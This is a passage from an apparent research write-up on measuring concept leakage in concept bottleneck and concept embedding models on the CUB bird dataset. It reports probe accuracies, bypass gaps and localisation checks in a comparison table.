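Saralajew and colleagues recommend reporting four things alongside task accuracy.

1. The accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that names the species using only the finished model's concept scores. The model's own accuracy minus the probe's is the bypass gap.
2. For models with concept vectors, the accuracy of a probe that uses the vectors.
3. The concept-only reference accuracy of the labels.
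4. For models with concept maps that show locations, a check that each score comes from the right part of the image, or that it falls when someone hides that part.

Their measurements of the concept embedding model on CUB are enough to fill in such a table. The reference accuracy in both columns comes from the workers' answers, since the class-level labels would give 100%.

| Quantity | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
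|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 76.9% | 67.5% |
| Concept accuracy | 94.9% | 79.8% |
| Probe on concept scores | 69.7% | 52.2% |
| Bypass gap | 7.2 points | 15.3 points |
| Probe on scores rounded to yes or no | 69.5% | 38.8% |
| Probe on concept vectors | 75.0% | 68.6% |
| Concept-only reference accuracy | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Fall in concept score after blurring its part (0-to-1 scale) | 0.034, or 0.017 more than blurring a random area | – |

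Papers usually report the first two rows. The others show that, with per-image labels, the model's species accuracy is about 15 points higher than its concept scores allow, and that its vectors contain the missing information. After rounding, the scores support an accuracy of 38.8%, almost exactly the reference. With class-level labels, rounding barely lowers accuracy, because even the yes-or-no answers identify the species. Rounding the scores is a common remedy for leakage, but it can't remove information that the labels supply.

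A small bypass gap does not necessarily mean that a model bypasses its concepts. With class-level labels, the plain bottleneck model has a gap of 3.6 points even though its label predictor receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may come from training the label predictor together with the rest of the model, while the probe is trained afterwards.

The probe can also show where information about the species enters the scores. In models trained on class-level labels that compute each concept from its own features, the probe reached 72% accuracy when the network saw the whole bird. It reached 43%, 32% and 16% when each score came from a patch 33, 17 and 9 pixels wide, respectively. Training the 33-pixel model on the species as well raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. This change would look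 like an improvement in a paper that reported only task accuracy.

CUB has everything needed for such a table, because its original files include per-image answers and the positions of body parts. AwA2 labels concepts only by species, so its concept-only reference is 100% and sets no useful limit. For AwA2, researchers can fill in only the probe results without collecting new labels.
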